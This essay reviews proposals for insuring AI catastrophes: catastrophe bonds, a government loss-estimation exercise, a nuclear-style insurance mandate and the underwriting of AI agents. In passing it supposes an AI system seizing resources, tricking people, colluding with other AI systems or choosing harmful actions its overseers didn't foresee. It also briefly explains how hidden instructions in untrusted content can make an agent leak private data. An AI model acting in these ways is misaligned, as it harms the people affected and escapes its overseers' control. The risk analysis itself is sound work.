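The correction matters much less than the assumed 2% yearly chance of a total loss, for which Reti and Weil give no derivation. At a spread of 10%, investors would lose money on average if that chance were above 10%. This is only five times the assumed figure, and estimates of AI harm can easily differ by more. The bonds would also be expensive for developers. At a multiple of 4 to 6, they could expect to get back 17 to 25 cents of each dollar they paid, compared with 59 cents for the World Bank's pandemic bonds and swaps.

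Reti and Weil discuss three triggers for a payout. Court awards would match a developer's actual liability but might take years. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, would allow a quick payout. An index of AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which company was at fault, but would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all developers. As a compromise, the money could go into escrow after a measured event and stay there until a court confirmed liability. This protects investors from a false alarm but brings back the delay.

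The event would be hard to define. A reader's comment below the essay asks whether an AI system "controls" money in a fund that bears a human's name, and what happens if it tricks a person into helping or works with AI systems from other developers. Leung and colleagues think nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond because no accepted measurement tracks insured losses closely enough. An outage is easy to measure, for example, but an AI model that misread contracts for three months without going offline could cause far larger claims, and a bond triggered by outages would pay nothing.

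The pandemic bonds had a similar weakness because they depended on reported cases. With AI, a developer sponsoring a bond would also hold much of the evidence, because it keeps the records of what its system did. It might therefore be able to hide an event from bondholders, which an insurer can't do with a hurricane.

Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of investors' technology shares, as Reti and Weil acknowledge. Suppose a pension fund holds $10 million of the bonds and $300 million of technology shares. A disaster that wiped out the bonds and cut the value of the shares by 20% would cost the fund $70 million. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could also bet against technology shares. But such bets lose money when the shares rise, so these investors would want a higher spread to cover those losses.

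The effect on safety might also be small. If each of the five developers had $100 million of cover, moving from the top of Reti and Weil's price range to the bottom would save each one $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. They add that if the bonds failed to sell, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't trust the trigger.

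### A data call for AI

In an August 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues propose that the US government run an exercise for AI like the Treasury's annual exercise for terrorism. An agency would describe an AI disaster in detail, and insurers would report what they would owe. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

They acknowledge the main objection, which is that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, so the exercise might have to grow until it looked little like the Treasury's. They reply that the estimates would still be useful because a cyber attack or a biological weapon would do much the same kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved. This is a good answer about the damage, but it doesn't address the insurance terms. If more insurers adopt AI exclusions, their reported losses will fall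 even though the disaster would be just as bad. The agency would need to ask for losses both with and without the exclusions.

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes that underwriters estimate probabilities, which the Treasury's exercise leaves out. The paper divides disasters into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined and those that nobody has imagined. If underwriters estimate that an imagined kind of disaster has a yearly rate of λ and an average loss of ξ, it adds λξ to expected annual losses. An analyst who relies on the past and counts only a share π of that risk underestimates expected annual losses by (1 − π)λξ. With a rate of 2%, an average loss of $10 billion and a share of 30%, the underestimate is $140 million a year.

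But this formula measures the distance from the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If the true rate were 0.2%, the true expected loss would be $20 million, and the analyst's $60 million would be much closer than the underwriters' $200 million. The paper allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average zero.

The argument for having one group write the scenarios and another estimate them is that people might find it harder to be sceptical about a frightening story they wrote themselves. Suppose underwriters have assessed nine scenarios of one kind, with an average expected loss of $100 million a year and a typical annual rate of 1%. A tenth describes a $1 trillion disaster. If the underwriters give it the usual 1%, its expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the average over all ten rises to $1.09 billion. If they examine it sceptically and settle on 1 in 100,000,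 its expected loss is $10 million and the average falls to $91 million.

Separation therefore improves the estimate only if, as the imagined disaster grows, underwriters lower the rate fast enough to offset the larger loss. (As printed, the paper's condition requires a negative number to exceed a positive one, so it makes sense only if it refers to the size of the reduction.) Carpenter and colleagues assume, offering no evidence, that underwriters' errors shrink as the disaster gets bigger. Underwriters have erred in both directions. In surveys they charged more when experts disagreed, and before Hurricane Andrew they dismissed a storm that then happened.

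The mathematics is also valid only if each round of scenarios is independent and disasters arrive at random at a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may instead come in a series after someone discovers a new exploit. They warn that published scenarios could help criminals, or an AI system that chose harmful actions its overseers hadn't imagined. Some scenarios might have to stay secret, which would make it harder for insurers to pool what they learn.

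### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is an earlier technology that insurers had to cover before it had a record of disasters. At first no insurer would, and the American government had to intervene. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only that industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums by an engineering score. He argues that when claims are absent and a single loss could be huge, insurers turn to causal models of how a loss would happen. Hurricane models are another of his examples. Trout works for AIUC, though it didn't fund the research.

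He also finds that insurers entering a new market usually start instead by selling small limits, doing little modelling and waiting for claims to come in. They may charge too little, to win customers and collect data sooner. The AI policies of 2026 fit this pattern. Insurance insiders told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, and AIUC's limit is half that. When a risk is too large to learn about by waiting, insurers tend to leave the market.

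Trout therefore wants a law that makes the few leading AI developers each buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes and bars them from buying it from their own captives. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few hundred million dollars of cover to cost 6% to 10% of the limit, and insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or the government would make insurers form a pool. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, 12 to 20 times the amount in Reti and Weil's example.

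A mutual would also have very few members. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 8%, it would collect $800 million a year. One full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums, or twelve and a half years if a shared fault led all five developers to claim in full. The mutual would therefore need large amounts of capital beyond its premiums from the start.

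The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, because cyber insurers have struggled to do this with their own customers. In reply, Trout concedes much of this but thinks crude measures, such as the size of a developer's operations, would still make developers pay more for deploying more. That seems right, but such pricing falls well short of what nuclear insurers do. They can inspect a reactor that will run for decades, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months.

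His evidence that insurers can price such risks is weaker. He finds that they do fairly well with dangers they know they understand poorly, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with those they never thought of, such as the business closures of 2020. He judges this partly by whether the cover has been profitable, but cover for rare disasters can stay profitable for decades even if insurers charge far too little for it.

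A sole insurer might even resist higher safety standards. If courts judge developers by normal industry practice, raising that standard exposes policyholders who fall short of it to more claims, which the insurer must pay. Trout would avoid this through strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

### Underwriting AI agents

To insure an AI agent, an underwriter needs to know what the agent has permission to do as well as how often it is wrong. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard. Leung and colleagues highlight three permissions that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content such as web pages, and the ability to send information out. An outsider can trick an agent with all three into leaking data by hiding instructions in something it reads. Filters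 catch about 95% of known attacks. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Removing any one permission blocks this route, but no insurer appears to base its price directly on these permissions.

Munich Re charges for its performance guarantees by volume of use, and its customers report regularly, so it can spot a cluster of failures early. An insurer could go further and use an AI agent's activity logs to price its coverage, much as car insurers use devices that record how people drive. Trout cites a study of such devices by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, which found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring and that those who accepted it became 30% safer.

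Logs would mainly help insurers price small, frequent failures. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks and makes 100 errors that cost $1,000 each. The insurer can estimate the expected loss from these errors at 10 cents a task, give or take a cent. A $500 million loss once in a billion tasks would add another 50 cents a task, but the logs would almost certainly contain no example of one. The next update to the AI model could change both figures.

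### Losses too large to insure

All these proposals offer little cover compared with the disasters that people discuss.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| AIUC's limit for one policy | $50m |
| Bonds for five developers, by the usual definition of the multiple | $417m–625m |
| Reti and Weil's hope for the bond market within years | $3bn–5bn |
| Trout's minimum cover for five developers | $10bn |
| A modelled attack on American nuclear power stations | over $240bn |
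| A major cyber attack in a 2023 Lloyd's scenario | $3.5tn |

Carpenter and colleagues cite the nuclear figure from the Treasury's work, and Trout cites the Lloyd's scenario, which counts losses to the whole world economy. Even $10 billion would cover only about 4% of the nuclear figure and 0.3% of the Lloyd's figure. A government could pay more, because it can borrow and tax after the event. Leung and colleagues expect a public programme for AI to come last, if at all, because no AI disaster has yet led to one, as the attacks of 2001 did for terrorism.

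Governments could not cover some losses either. Another reader of Reti and Weil's essay objects that the catastrophes people fear most would leave no courts, measurements or industry. A bond needs all three, as well as safe assets that keep their value. No payment could compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive it.

Reti and Weil hope that the bonds would make even extinction less likely by rewarding safer developers. The limit on cover weakens that incentive. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of cover, a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion disaster and a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion one. The expected harm is $2.02 billion a year, but expected claims are only $22 million, because the insurer pays $2 billion for either disaster. Halving the chance of the larger disaster would reduce expected harm by $1 billion a year but expected claims by only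 $1 million.
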